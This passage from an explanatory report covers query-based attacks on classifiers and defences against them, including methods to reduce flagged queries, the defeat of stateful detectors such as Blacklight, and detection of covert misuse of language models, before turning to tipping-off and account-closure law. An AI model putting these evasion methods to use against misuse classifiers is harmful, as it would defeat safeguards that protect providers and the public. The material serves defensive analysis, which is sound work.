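The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer tried. The worst run took almost 6.5 million. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. They also overstate how many queries a skilled spammer would need, because the procedure was designed to be easy to analyse and used no knowledge of spam.

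Some rules don't leak in this way. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes exactly two messages. An attacker who knows one of them gets no hint about the other from any number of refusals, and has to guess. Queries are efficient only where similar inputs tend to get similar answers, and that same property lets a classifier recognise harmful requests it has never seen.

From 2017, researchers applied the same idea to image classifiers. Their attacks use only the class the classifier returns to search for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The first, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later attacks needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran several of these attacks against one classifier until the typical change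 had shrunk to a fixed size. That size is easier to reach than the one in the original Boundary Attack tests. They limited the size in two ways, so the table's two groups of rows are not comparable with each other.

| Attack | What the limit applied to | Median queries | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change to the image | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary | Overall change to the image | 4,555 | 3,843 |
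| Sign-OPT | Overall change to the image | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change to the image | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | Largest change to any pixel | 328 | 244 |

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that one-bit feedback had also sufficed against deployed AI safeguards.

### The cost of a flagged query

The last column of the table matters more than the one before it. A social media site does not mind if someone uploads hundreds of holiday pictures, but it may suspend an account after a few pornographic ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate an attacker's cost as

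cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

where a flag costs much more than an ordinary query. By this measure all the attacks in the table were expensive, because at least half of their queries landed on the wrong side of the boundary.

An attacker can reduce the number of flags by searching differently. Halving takes 20 queries on the parcel machine, but the machine rejects about half of the parcels. To get fewer rejections, the attacker can start with the lightest parcel and add a gram at a time until the first rejection, or add a kilogram at a time until the first rejection and then search that last kilogram in grams.

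| Search for a limit between 0 and 1,000 kg | Queries at most | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 20 | About 10 |
| Steps of 1 kg, then steps of 1 g | About 2,000 | 2 |
| Steps of 1 g | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Mathematicians know this as the egg-dropping problem: finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the image attacks around it and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tested one attack against a commercial detector of nudity and sexual content, using 200 images. The original version needed 172 flagged queries to reach the target and the rebuilt version needed 79, though total queries rose from 225 to 311. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under a rule like that, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the rebuilt one 12.

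Reducing the number of flagged queries sometimes took too many queries overall to be useful. When the limit applied to the overall change to the image, the rebuilt attacks with the fewest flags made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the approach for ignoring unflagged queries, since such attacks can make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead to the number of flagged queries, since even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender. Both objections favour the provider, which can limit total queries as well as flags.

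An AI provider can penalize flags by suspending accounts or, more mildly, by charging for refusals, as Anthropic does. Counting flags works just as well when the provider explains each one, so a provider can offset fuller explanations by tolerating fewer flags. But innocent users collect flags too. At the rates Google DeepMind measured for its large-model classifier, a security engineer would reach Meta's limit of seven flags after about 50 legitimate questions, and someone with ordinary coding requests would reach it after about 2,300. A strict limit without an exception for verified professionals would therefore remove many people who test systems for a living.

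### Watching for repeated probing

A provider can also detect an attacker's search for the boundary, because it involves sending many nearly identical inputs, which few ordinary users do. To catch this, stateful detection checks each query against earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this as an advantage that defenders had neglected. Its system kept a history of each account's images and banned accounts whose images were too similar. A later system, Blacklight, rejected near-copies of images sent by any user, so opening new accounts no longer helped. It stopped every attack that its designers tried.

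Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, defeated Blacklight and three other stateful systems by using the detector as a second oracle. Each rejection revealed that two images were too similar. Their attack first used these rejections to learn how far apart its queries had to be, then kept them just far enough apart. For every system and data set they tested, at least one version of the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

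The defence made attacks only slightly more expensive. One attack that needed about 900 queries against an unprotected classifier needed about 1,500 against Blacklight, which added less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost was about $18. Where the detector banned accounts instead of rejecting images, the older attacks were enough without the new method, and Feng and colleagues ran them with between 2 and 21 accounts.

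They then made Blacklight stricter. Its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every version of their attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On 10 million harmless queries, that change would raise the number of wrongful rejections from 20,000 to 90,000. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on how much such a detector can catch and argue that every detector of this type has to trade detection against false positives.

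Feng and colleagues also considered giving suspected attackers random answers, which would deprive them of reliable information about the classifier. This resembles the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and has similar weaknesses. An attacker could detect the random answers from their distribution, and a random answer will sometimes be the mistake the attacker wants.

Repeated probing is harder to recognise with language models, because honest users also send nearly identical queries. They rephrase a question after a poor answer, and they have even more reason to after a refusal. A provider that advises users to reword and retry, as Google does, has to allow for those retries, because a detector that looks for similar queries would treat them as an attack.

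There is still little evidence from text. Blacklight cut a standard attack's success rate against a film-review classifier from 100% to 0%, but in a preliminary test Feng and colleagues raised it back to 78%, changing 20% of the words on average.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, the misuse of language models through many requests that each look harmless. Its detector scores every request, keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones however old they are, and has a language model judge them together. The paper measures the probability that the detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging requests together raised this from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one the researchers had trained for the task.

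A value of 0.86 still leaves many false positives. When Brown and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of harmful cases, and one in 100 of a harmful user's requests was harmful, only 13% of its flags were correct. Judging each request separately was far worse, with 1.5% correct, but 13% is still too low to justify banning anyone without a further check. The test users were also artificial, assembled from exam-style questions, and none was probing a classifier for its boundary. The results support keeping a history of each user's requests, but do not show how well this would stop query attacks.

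The detector also depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could switch between accounts, and suggest that providers make throwaway identities harder to obtain, such as through stricter identity or payment checks. They argue that action against accounts can work even when single requests look plausible, and cite Anthropic's report on a cyber espionage campaign in which the company identified and banned the accounts involved.

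### Encryption servers that said too much

Designers of encrypted web connections spent two decades trying to hide the yes-or-no answers that servers gave away. In the 1990s a browser opened a secure connection by choosing a secret number, padding it to a fixed format and encrypting it with the server's public key. The server decrypted the result and returned an error if the format was wrong.

In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could use this error to recover the secret. RSA, the encryption method, lets anyone multiply an encrypted number by a factor of their choice without knowing the number. An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted secret could therefore send the server altered versions of it. Whenever the server accepted the format, the attacker knew that the multiplied number lay within a narrow range, which narrowed the range for the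 secret. The search worked on the same principle as the one with the parcels, but it took about a million queries because most of the altered versions failed the check.

The designers revised the standard to hide the answer. A server that found a wrong format would continue with a random number, so the connection failed later in the same way whatever the cause. This worked only if programmers removed every other difference in behaviour, and many did not. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that variations of the 1998 attack still worked on servers belonging to Facebook and PayPal.

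Serge Vaudenay discovered another such oracle in 2002, in the way many systems encrypted the data itself. The sender filled up the last block of a message with padding. If a server revealed whether the padding was correct, an attacker could decrypt the message one byte at a time, with about 128 queries per byte on average. Returning the same error for every failure helped only until 2003, when Vaudenay and three colleagues told the failures apart by timing the replies. A server that found bad padding skipped a later check and replied sooner. Designers then made servers carry out that check every time. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson showed that the check took slightly longer for some messages than for others, and used the tiny difference to recover text.

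Designers finally fixed the problem with authenticated encryption, in which every message carries a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The server verifies the tag before using any of the decrypted content. An attacker who alters a message cannot produce a valid tag, so the server rejects the message whatever it contains. The attacker learns only that the message was altered, which they already knew. TLS 1.3, the web encryption standard published in 2018, permits only this kind of encryption for data and drops the key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked.

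AI providers that rely on vague refusals can expect similar trouble, because differences in delay or style may still show which system intervened. But they cannot adopt the eventual fix for encryption servers, which is to check a cryptographic tag and ignore the content of any forged message. A misuse classifier must respond to content, and strangers are entitled to send it requests. Verified access comes closest, since the provider checks who is asking before deciding how much to reveal. It is a much weaker check than a cryptographic tag, because an approved user can still turn malicious or lose control of an account.

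### Can a classifier do without secrecy?

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, a principle the military cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what this means for AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They grant that secrecy can help, since an attacker must first find out how a hidden system works, but they object to relying on it as the main protection. Designers who do so tend to feel safer than they are, and outsiders who might have found and reported the flaws never see the system.

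Kerckhoffs's principle confines secrecy to a key, which is short, random and easy to replace. An attacker who guesses the key wrong also doesn't learn whether the guess was close. Twenty wrong guesses at a 128-bit key rule out only 20 of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, whereas 20 answers from the parcel machine eliminated all but a millionth of the range.

A learned classifier's secret is its boundary rather than such a key, and each answer it gives reveals part of that boundary. Replacing the boundary takes weeks or months, as Anthropic's work on Fable 5 showed. The provider can move the threshold at once, but only by accepting more false positives or more false negatives. A replacement trained to enforce the same rules will also tend to have a similar boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an input that fools one model sometimes fools another, so some of what an attacker learned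 may still work against the replacement.

Hall and colleagues identify a related difference. Developers train AI systems to do well on a chosen measure, and people who know the measure can game it, so publishing how such a system works can make it less useful. Hall and colleagues see no good counterpart to this in computer security. Their point is about AI in general, but it applies especially to misuse classifiers, because attackers want to lower the scores these classifiers produce.

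So the principle holds for classifiers in a weaker form. A provider has good reason to withhold scores, exact thresholds and the passage that triggered a flag, because these save an attacker many queries and the provider cannot quickly replace what they reveal. But it should test its safeguards on the assumption that a patient attacker will eventually learn where parts of the boundary lie, much as Anthropic did with its automated attacker. If a safeguard fails that test, making error messages vaguer will only delay attackers from getting past it.

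The principle applies more fully to information other than the exact boundary. An attacker who knows the written rule, the error rates or the appeal procedure still has no score to lower, and outsiders need this information to judge whether the classifier is fair. Computer security researchers commonly take a middle course between publishing a flaw and hiding it. They report it privately to the company and publish it after a delay, and many companies pay for such reports. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt a clear disclosure process of their own, but warn against copying the one from computer security unchanged. The provider of a misuse classifier could give approved testers the scores and thresholds that it withholds from everyone else.

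## Tipping-off offences in Britain, Australia and the European Union

Banks also run automated systems that flag suspicious behaviour, and the law limits what they may tell the people flagged. An employee who tells a customer that the bank has reported them to the authorities may be committing a crime called tipping off. These laws are a partial precedent for an AI provider that wants to keep its flags secret, because they support keeping some reports secret but leave banks free to tell customers a good deal about what attracted attention.

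### How suspicion reporting works

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, reviewed the British system in 2019. According to its report, *Anti-money laundering* (2019), banks and other regulated firms, including many law firms, must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, which broadly means handling or disguising the proceeds of crime. The Court of Appeal has held that suspicion requires only thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. The underlying crime can be of any kind and any size, and an employee who fails to report can be prosecuted personally. SARs go to a unit of the National Crime Agency, which makes them available to police forces.

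Sometimes a bank also needs the agency's consent to make a payment, because making one that it suspects involves criminal money could itself be a money laundering offence. The bank holds the payment for up to seven working days while it waits for an answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold the payment for another 31 days, which a judge can extend by up to 186 days. As with a blocked request to an AI model, the customer will notice that the payment has not gone through even if the bank does not explain why.

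In the year to March 2018, the agency received 463,938 reports, of which 22,619 asked for consent. It refused consent in 1,291 cases, though it later granted it in 440 of them, and closed about 2,000 others because the reports were seriously deficient. In the great majority of cases, the bank could therefore process the payment, although consent did not clear the customer. Thousands of people had money held up without an explanation before the authorities chose not to stop the payment.

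The Law Commission gives two reasons for not telling customers that they have been reported. A suspect who learns of the report could seriously affect the outcome of an investigation, and could also work out who made the report if only a few people knew about the transaction. *Tipping off*, the December 2022 guidance from Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, also treated secrecy partly as protection for the customer's privacy and reputation, because a suspicion is not proof. That is a good reason not to tell the customer's employer or neighbours, but it does not justify hiding the report from the customer.

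Tipping off a suspect also creates a different danger from a query attack, in which a spammer, for example, tests a filter to learn how it behaves. A money launderer who learns of a report finds out that the authorities may be looking at them in particular, and can move the money or destroy evidence. Banks would have this reason to keep reports secret even if everyone knew which transactions their systems flag.

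### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards behind these laws. Under Recommendation 21 (FATF, 2012), countries should forbid financial institutions and their staff to disclose that they are filing a report or related information. They should also protect people who report in good faith from liability for breaching confidentiality. The recommended ban applies whether or not the disclosure would harm an investigation.

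FATF's members assess one another, and a country that does badly may end up on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. Gibson (2024) records in *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Amendment Bill 2024* that the Australian government was preparing for an assessment in 2026–27 and feared the economic consequences of a listing. A government that wanted to abolish the tipping-off offence would have to weigh that risk.

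### What each law makes secret

Britain has two tipping-off offences for people in regulated businesses, both in section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. The first is disclosing that someone has made a report, including one to the firm's own money laundering officer, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation that might follow. The second is disclosing that a money laundering investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice it. Either offence can bring up to two years in prison. Neither covers disclosing an alert from a bank's monitoring software until someone acts on the alert.

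The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, says in *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* that a person does not commit the first offence if they neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Section 333D provides the same protection for the second.

The exceptions mostly let professionals talk to one another. Under section 333B of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, employees can discuss a report with colleagues in the same firm, and banks can share it within their group if the recipient is in Britain, the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent rules. Section 333C permits some disclosures between separate institutions, and section 333D permits disclosure to a supervisor. The only exception for the client's benefit lets lawyers and similar advisers tell a client about a report to dissuade the client from committing an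 offence.

A recent case has made it harder to argue that telling a suspect about an investigation did no harm. In June 2018 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) told the solicitor William Osmond that it was investigating a £4 million loan that his client had made towards a house in Mayfair. Osmond told the client at once and travelled to Malta to discuss it. A jury convicted him of tipping off and of forging a letter, and the judge gave him a nine-month suspended sentence for the two offences together (SFO, 2023).

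The Court of Appeal refused Osmond leave to appeal in July 2026. Solicitors Journal's *R v William Osmond* (2026) describes the case as the first on this second offence to reach the court. Osmond's lawyers had argued that nothing showed any damage to the investigation. But prosecutors need to prove only that damage was likely when the disclosure was made, according to *Court of Appeal upholds solicitor's conviction* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The judges indicated that telling the target of an investigation about it is inherently likely to cause damage. The target might, for example, tailor evidence or influence witnesses. British law therefore makes the offence depend on likely harm, but a bank that tells the suspect can seldom rely on that condition to avoid liability.

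Australia used to go further. Its old offence barred a firm from disclosing a suspicious matter report (Australia's term for a SAR) or anything from which someone could reasonably infer that the firm had filed one or had to. A bank that wanted to drop a customer because of odd transactions had to explain its decision without letting the customer infer that there was a report, a difficulty that Coburn, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) raise in *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act*. Designers of encrypted web connections faced a similar problem, since they had to remove every difference in behaviour that revealed protected information.

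Since 31 March 2025, the Australian offence has covered only disclosures that would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation. The bill set the start for 2026, but the Parliament of Australia's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Amendment Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024) recommended bringing it forward by a year. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of about A$39,000, or both. AUSTRAC's *Tipping off*, updated in December 2025, explains that a person can commit the offence without knowing that a disclosure will harm an investigation, or that an investigation exists. Australian bank staff therefore have less protection than British staff if they misjudge the risk. While the bill was before Parliament, the Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, called the new test uncertain and asked for examples in the law itself, as Gibson notes.

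The change mainly helps people other than the suspect. A bank can now discuss a report with a consultant who is fixing its controls, or with a scam victim who needs help recovering money, if this does not endanger an investigation. But telling the customer about the report is still the first example on AUSTRAC's list of disclosures that could endanger an investigation.

The European Union's ban is broader and applies whether or not the disclosure would cause harm. *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), part of Regulation 2024/1624, will apply from July 2027. It forbids a firm to tell a customer that it has sent, is sending or will send a report, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is or may be under way. The firm also may not reveal that it is assessing, or has assessed, the customer's transactions for suspicion, so the ban covers even customers it has checked and cleared.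 Lawyers, accountants and similar advisers can still dissuade a client from illegal activity.

| Law | What firms must keep secret | Must the disclosure threaten an investigation? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A report that someone has made; an investigation under way or under consideration | Yes, prejudice must be likely | Two years |
| Australia before 31 March 2025 | A report, a duty to report, or anything from which someone could reasonably infer either | No | Two years |
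| Australia since then | A report or duty to report, and certain official demands for information | Yes, prejudice must be a reasonable expectation | Two years |
| European Union from July 2027 | Assessments for suspicion, reports (including planned ones) and analyses | No | None in Article 73 itself |

In AI terms, British and Australian law restricts disclosure of what happens after a flag, once a person has formed a suspicion or the authorities have become involved. The European rule comes closer to restricting disclosure of the flag itself. None of the three makes the general rules for detecting money laundering secret.

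### Questioning a customer about unusual deposits

AUSTRAC uses an invented customer, Sammy, to illustrate what bank staff can say. Sammy works part-time in hospitality and receives government payments. For years his account at "SomeBank" shows only wages, benefits and everyday spending. Then many small deposits arrive from other Australian accounts, with labels such as "gift" and "tickets". Sammy starts withdrawing large amounts of cash and shopping at expensive stores. The bank's monitoring system flags the change, and its financial crime team decides to find out more.

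A staff member phones Sammy to ask about the recent transactions and where the money came from. The bank explains that money laundering law and its own customer protection policy require it to follow up significant changes in account activity. Sammy's explanation does not match the bank's information or any legitimate activity it can verify. The transactions also fit known signs of laundering linked to drug trafficking. The bank concludes that it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, files a report within three business days and keeps a record of what it told Sammy.

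AUSTRAC considers this lawful because the bank described the call as part of its normal process and did not give Sammy enough information to establish that it had grounds to suspect a crime. The bank withheld only its conclusion and the report. Sammy knows that it noticed a change, which transactions it asked about and which body of law it was applying, and this gives him a fair idea of the trigger. If he is laundering money, he could conclude that the deposits were too frequent and spread them over more accounts.

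This makes the example an awkward precedent for an AI provider that hides the reason for a flag. The bank accepts some risk of teaching a criminal what looks suspicious because it needs the customer's explanation. An innocent customer might have a simple one, such as collecting money from friends for concert tickets, and can give it before the bank reports anyone. A user has no such chance if the provider blocks a request automatically and never asks about it.

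SomeBank also did most of its talking before it had formed a suspicion. Reasonable questions at that stage are generally safe in Australia, and the Law Society tells British solicitors that they can and should question clients. European banks will have less freedom to explain their questions. Telling Sammy that the bank is following up changes in his account comes close to telling him that it is assessing his transactions, which Article 73 forbids if the assessment is for suspected money laundering. A European bank may be able to describe the questions as a routine update of customer information, but Sammy would then learn less about why it is calling.

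### When a genuine reason misleads

AUSTRAC advises firms, where possible, to give customers "genuine reasons" that do not point to suspicion. A firm asking a customer for more information might say that it needs up-to-date details or is following a standard procedure. A firm ending the relationship might say that the customer's activities fall outside its risk appetite, that the customer did not answer its questions satisfactorily, or that it has decided not to pay for the extra controls the account would need. This advice rules out invented reasons, but a true reason can still mislead the customer about what is happening.

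AUSTRAC's second example comes closer to this. "SmallSend", a money transfer business, has a customer called Alice, an international student who usually receives modest sums from her parents. She begins to bring in large amounts of cash and send it to several people in another country. SmallSend asks where the cash came from and explains that the law and company policy require this check when a customer's activity changes significantly. AUSTRAC approves of SmallSend saying that it asked because of a general requirement "rather than because they thought the behaviour was suspicious".

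SmallSend's explanation was fair because at that point it had only classed the transfers as unusual, and it formed its suspicion after hearing Alice's answers. If it had already decided to report Alice, the explanation would still have been true, but she would have been wrong to think that a good answer might settle the matter. This situation can easily arise, because AUSTRAC's older guidance expected firms to be able to keep questioning most customers discreetly after forming a suspicion.

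Alice may also have been in danger. She said she was sending the money as a favour to friends, and SmallSend knew criminals recruit foreign students to move money. A plain warning might have made her stop, but Australia's exception for dissuading customers from crime covers only lawyers and accountants. SmallSend could probably give every customer a leaflet about such recruitment without revealing anything about Alice. An AI provider can similarly publish general advice on prohibited uses, though this is easier to ignore than a personal warning.

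Reasons for ending a relationship can mislead more seriously, because the customer may act on them. If a bank says it is closing an account because documents are missing, but would close it even if the customer supplied them all, the missing documents are a pretext. "Outside our risk appetite" avoids this problem because it is true of almost any closure, but it gives the customer nothing to correct. AUSTRAC notes that giving customers reasons of this kind can make a court less likely to ask the firm later for information about the report. This protects the investigation, but it also benefits the bank by making its mistakes harder to challenge.

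A customer may ask bank staff, "Have you reported me?" If staff say "no" whenever that is true and decline to answer otherwise, the customer can infer that a refusal means yes. The bank can avoid both revealing a report and lying by refusing to discuss reports with any customer, whether or not it has filed one. AUSTRAC suggests standard forms and scripts, which help staff respond consistently. None of the three laws requires a firm to make a false statement, so they are a poor precedent for the disguised answers of Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard.

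British lawyers sometimes have to withhold an explanation from an innocent client. The Law Society gives the example of Ms B, whose business deal has stalled. Her solicitor guesses that the solicitor on the other side has filed a report and is waiting for consent, but he cannot tell her this because he cannot be sure that it would do no harm. The Law Society suggests that he find a polite way of saying, "I cannot help you, I cannot tell you why I cannot help you", and send her elsewhere. A lawyer outside the regulated sector quickly works out the cause and can lawfully advise her about it, although she can do almost nothing except wait.

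In another of the Law Society's scenarios, a solicitor discovers that a client's business has not paid all its tax and that selling it would involve the proceeds of crime. The solicitor can discuss his report with that client because he is dissuading the client from an offence. Ms B learns less, even though she has done nothing wrong, because there is nothing to dissuade her from. This difference follows logically from the rule's purpose.

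### Prosecutions and the missing evidence

British prosecutors have rarely used the offence. Ministry of Justice figures for 2012 to 2021 show one prosecution for tipping off, which ended without a conviction, and 23 for failing to report, although firms filed hundreds of thousands of reports a year. By March 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, had prosecuted nobody for tipping off, according to its *Information on Proceeds of Crime Act* (2023). Osmond was the first solicitor the Serious Fraud Office prosecuted for tipping someone off after receiving one of its demands for information. There seems to be no published count for Australia, and the European rule has not yet taken effect.

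Bank staff may be obeying the law, or investigators may seldom find out when they break it. Osmond's case suggests that detection is hard. The SFO discovered what he had done when it searched his office and found handwritten notes of his conversations with the client, whereas a cashier who hints to a customer in person leaves no such record.

Evidence about the reporting system as a whole is also thin. In 2019 the Law Commission found too little data to measure how effective the system was, and no data on how police and other agencies used the reports. Its own analysis of a sample of reports, the first independent analysis of its kind in Britain, looked mainly at their quality. An association of lawyers who work on such cases told the commission that it could find only 36 cases with arrests in figures covering 634,113 reports. Two former senior detectives and Mike Levi, a professor at Cardiff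 University, replied that the agencies had good results but did not pass them on. FATF credited the reports with contributing to about 7,900 investigations and 1,400 convictions a year for money laundering. These figures differ partly because they count different things.

Even the highest of these numbers would show only that reports are useful, not that they would be less useful if customers knew about them. No published study appears to have measured whether keeping reports secret from customers protects investigations. The convictions do not show this either, because prosecutors never have to prove actual harm. The clearest illustration in AUSTRAC's guidance, a gambler who moves to another state after a pub employee warns him, is invented. Some suspects would plausibly run or hide their money if warned, but nobody knows how many, or how often the police would otherwise have acted on the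 report.

Australia's new tipping-off offence began in March 2025, about a year before most of the other reforms in the same bill were due to start. Researchers could therefore get some evidence of its effect by comparing investigations from that year with earlier ones. If results did not worsen, the old ban on anything that hinted at a report was probably broader than necessary. The comparison would provide little evidence about telling suspects directly, because Australian firms still cannot safely do that.

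## Bank account closures: giving reasons while a report stays secret

Losing a bank account can stop people from receiving wages and businesses from trading (FCA, *UK Payment Accounts*, 2023). Yet banks often close or freeze accounts without saying why. Some stay silent because they have reported the customer to the authorities, and an explanation could amount to tipping off. Others closed or froze the account for reasons unrelated to any report. A customer who is given no reason cannot tell which happened, or whether there is a mistake to correct.

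In 2026, American regulators told banks that they can explain a good deal without revealing a report, and Britain began to require explanations for some closures.

### What American banks may say

The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR), or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the customer it concerns. Banks file these reports with FinCEN, part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) gives two reasons for the secrecy besides the danger to investigations. Banks might file fewer reports if the reports were disclosed, and the people who file them could be in danger.

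Under the regulations, this ban does not cover the facts, transactions and documents behind a report. A bank may therefore discuss the date, amount and parties of a suspicious payment with the customer who made it, as long as the bank does not reveal that it has filed a report.

FinCEN and four banking regulators issued the joint statement on 2 September 2026 to make this clear. In June 2025 three of the regulators had asked the public how to reduce payment fraud, particularly cheque fraud. Some respondents wanted to know what bank staff could tell a customer whose transaction had led, or might lead, to a report. The agencies also cited an executive order of August 2025 against "politicized debanking", which means closing accounts because of customers' politics or beliefs.

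According to the statement, a bank may normally tell a customer that it has restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud, or rejected a cheque because it looked altered. It may also ask what a payment was for and where the money came from, and warn customers about known schemes, including ones they might be part of without realising. An American bank could therefore have plainly warned someone like Alice, the student in AUSTRAC's example who was sending cash abroad for friends.

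Suppose a bank rejects a cheque as counterfeit and closes the account of the person who paid it in. Anyone who knows that banks have to report suspected fraud can guess that the bank filed a report. In the American agencies' view, stating the underlying facts still does not count as revealing a report, even if a reasonable person who knows the filing rules could deduce one from them. Australia's old offence, by contrast, covered anything from which someone could reasonably infer a report. The American approach is easier for staff to follow because they need not predict what a well-informed listener might conclude. They still cannot confirm or deny that a report exists, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* points out.

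The statement changes no law and does not require banks to explain anything. It also calls for banks to judge each case separately, so it does not guarantee protection to a bank that says too much. A cautious bank may still prefer silence, because revealing a report risks penalties and saying nothing does not breach the secrecy rules. The law firm Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* argues that banks also face pressure to explain, since they can no longer cite SAR secrecy as their reason for saying nothing when an examiner, a complaining customer or a court asks.

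### Britain's duty to explain a closure

British payments law used to require banks to give two months' notice of most closures, but not reasons. Regulation 51B of HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires at least 90 days' notice for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. The notice must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers.

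These rights have large gaps. Under regulation 51A, someone who opened an account in 2020 keeps the old terms. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to waive the new protections. The new duties apply only when a bank ends the contract, not when it freezes an account. Regulations 51C and 51D add further exceptions.

| Reason for the closure | Must the bank explain? | Must it give 90 days' notice? |
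|---|---|---|
| Any reason not listed below | Yes | Yes |
| Customer harassed or threatened staff, or gave false information to get the account (51D) | Yes, without delay | No |
| Bank cannot complete the checks on the customer that money laundering law requires (51C) | No | No |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the account and serious crime (51C) | No | No |
| Bank reasonably believes the customer's trade involves, or is likely to involve, an offence, and that the customer used the account for it (51C) | No | No |
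| Immigration law, a regulator or a minister requires the closure (51C) | No | No |

Regulation 51B also provides that another legal duty prevails over these requirements "to the extent of the conflict". Under this clause alone, a bank that suspected a customer of laundering money would have to explain only as much as it could without breaking the law against tipping off. The serious crime exception removes the duty to explain altogether, even if the bank has filed no report and an explanation would harm no investigation.

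In the House of Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), Baroness Neville-Rolfe worried that banks could close accounts unfairly and leave the accused unable to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Lord Wilson, for the government, replied that banks need the exceptions to meet their other legal obligations and to handle complex situations such as financial crime.

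There is a practical case for the exception. A bank seldom knows whether the police are investigating, so it cannot easily judge how much it can safely say, and few people would want a suspected criminal to keep an account for another 90 days. But regulation 51D already drops the waiting period in some cases while keeping the explanation, and the government could have treated suspected crime in the same way. Instead, it made the exception easier to use. An early draft required a bank to have a reasonable belief that serious crime was involved. Financial firms objected that this was too demanding, and the final version requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025).

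The exception for incomplete checks is harder to defend. Charities told the FCA that customers often fail these checks because they find the bank's requests for information hard to meet or understand (*UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures*, 2024). Telling such a customer which document is missing could solve the problem and would reveal nothing secret, since the bank has already asked for it. The exception also removes the duty to send any termination notice, so the customer may not hear about the ombudsman.

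Banks must explain closures meant to protect their reputation or limit their credit risk, because none of the exceptions covers these reasons, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes.

### What Jayesh Shah learned in court

A long dispute between a businessman and HSBC shows that a British customer can find out little while an investigation might be under way, though much may emerge later. Mr Justice Supperstone (2012) set out the facts in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*. Jayesh Shah, who was based in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million to HSBC's private bank in London in July 2006. When he asked for it back in September, HSBC did not transfer it and told him only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". It had reported him to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), the forerunner of the National Crime Agency, which consented to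 the payment 11 days later.

Meanwhile, HSBC had also held back $7,282.50 that Shah owed to a former employee, who told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank demanded an explanation, which Shah could not give, and in 2007 it seized his investments. He and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

HSBC held back two more payments in February 2007. Its reporting officer said the first two reports were the only reason. OpenAI's temporary checks on every request from an account work similarly.

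Shah wanted to know which agency had received the reports, their reference numbers, and the facts that had prompted them. He also suggested that HSBC write a short letter confirming that he had been reported and cleared. HSBC refused. Supperstone ruled that the bank had no duty to provide any of this and had been obliged to withhold it until July 2007. He reasoned that a bank will rarely know whether its report has started an investigation, so it cannot tell whether answering would be a crime. An answer could have done harm even if Shah was innocent, because the police were also looking into other people and the source of the money.

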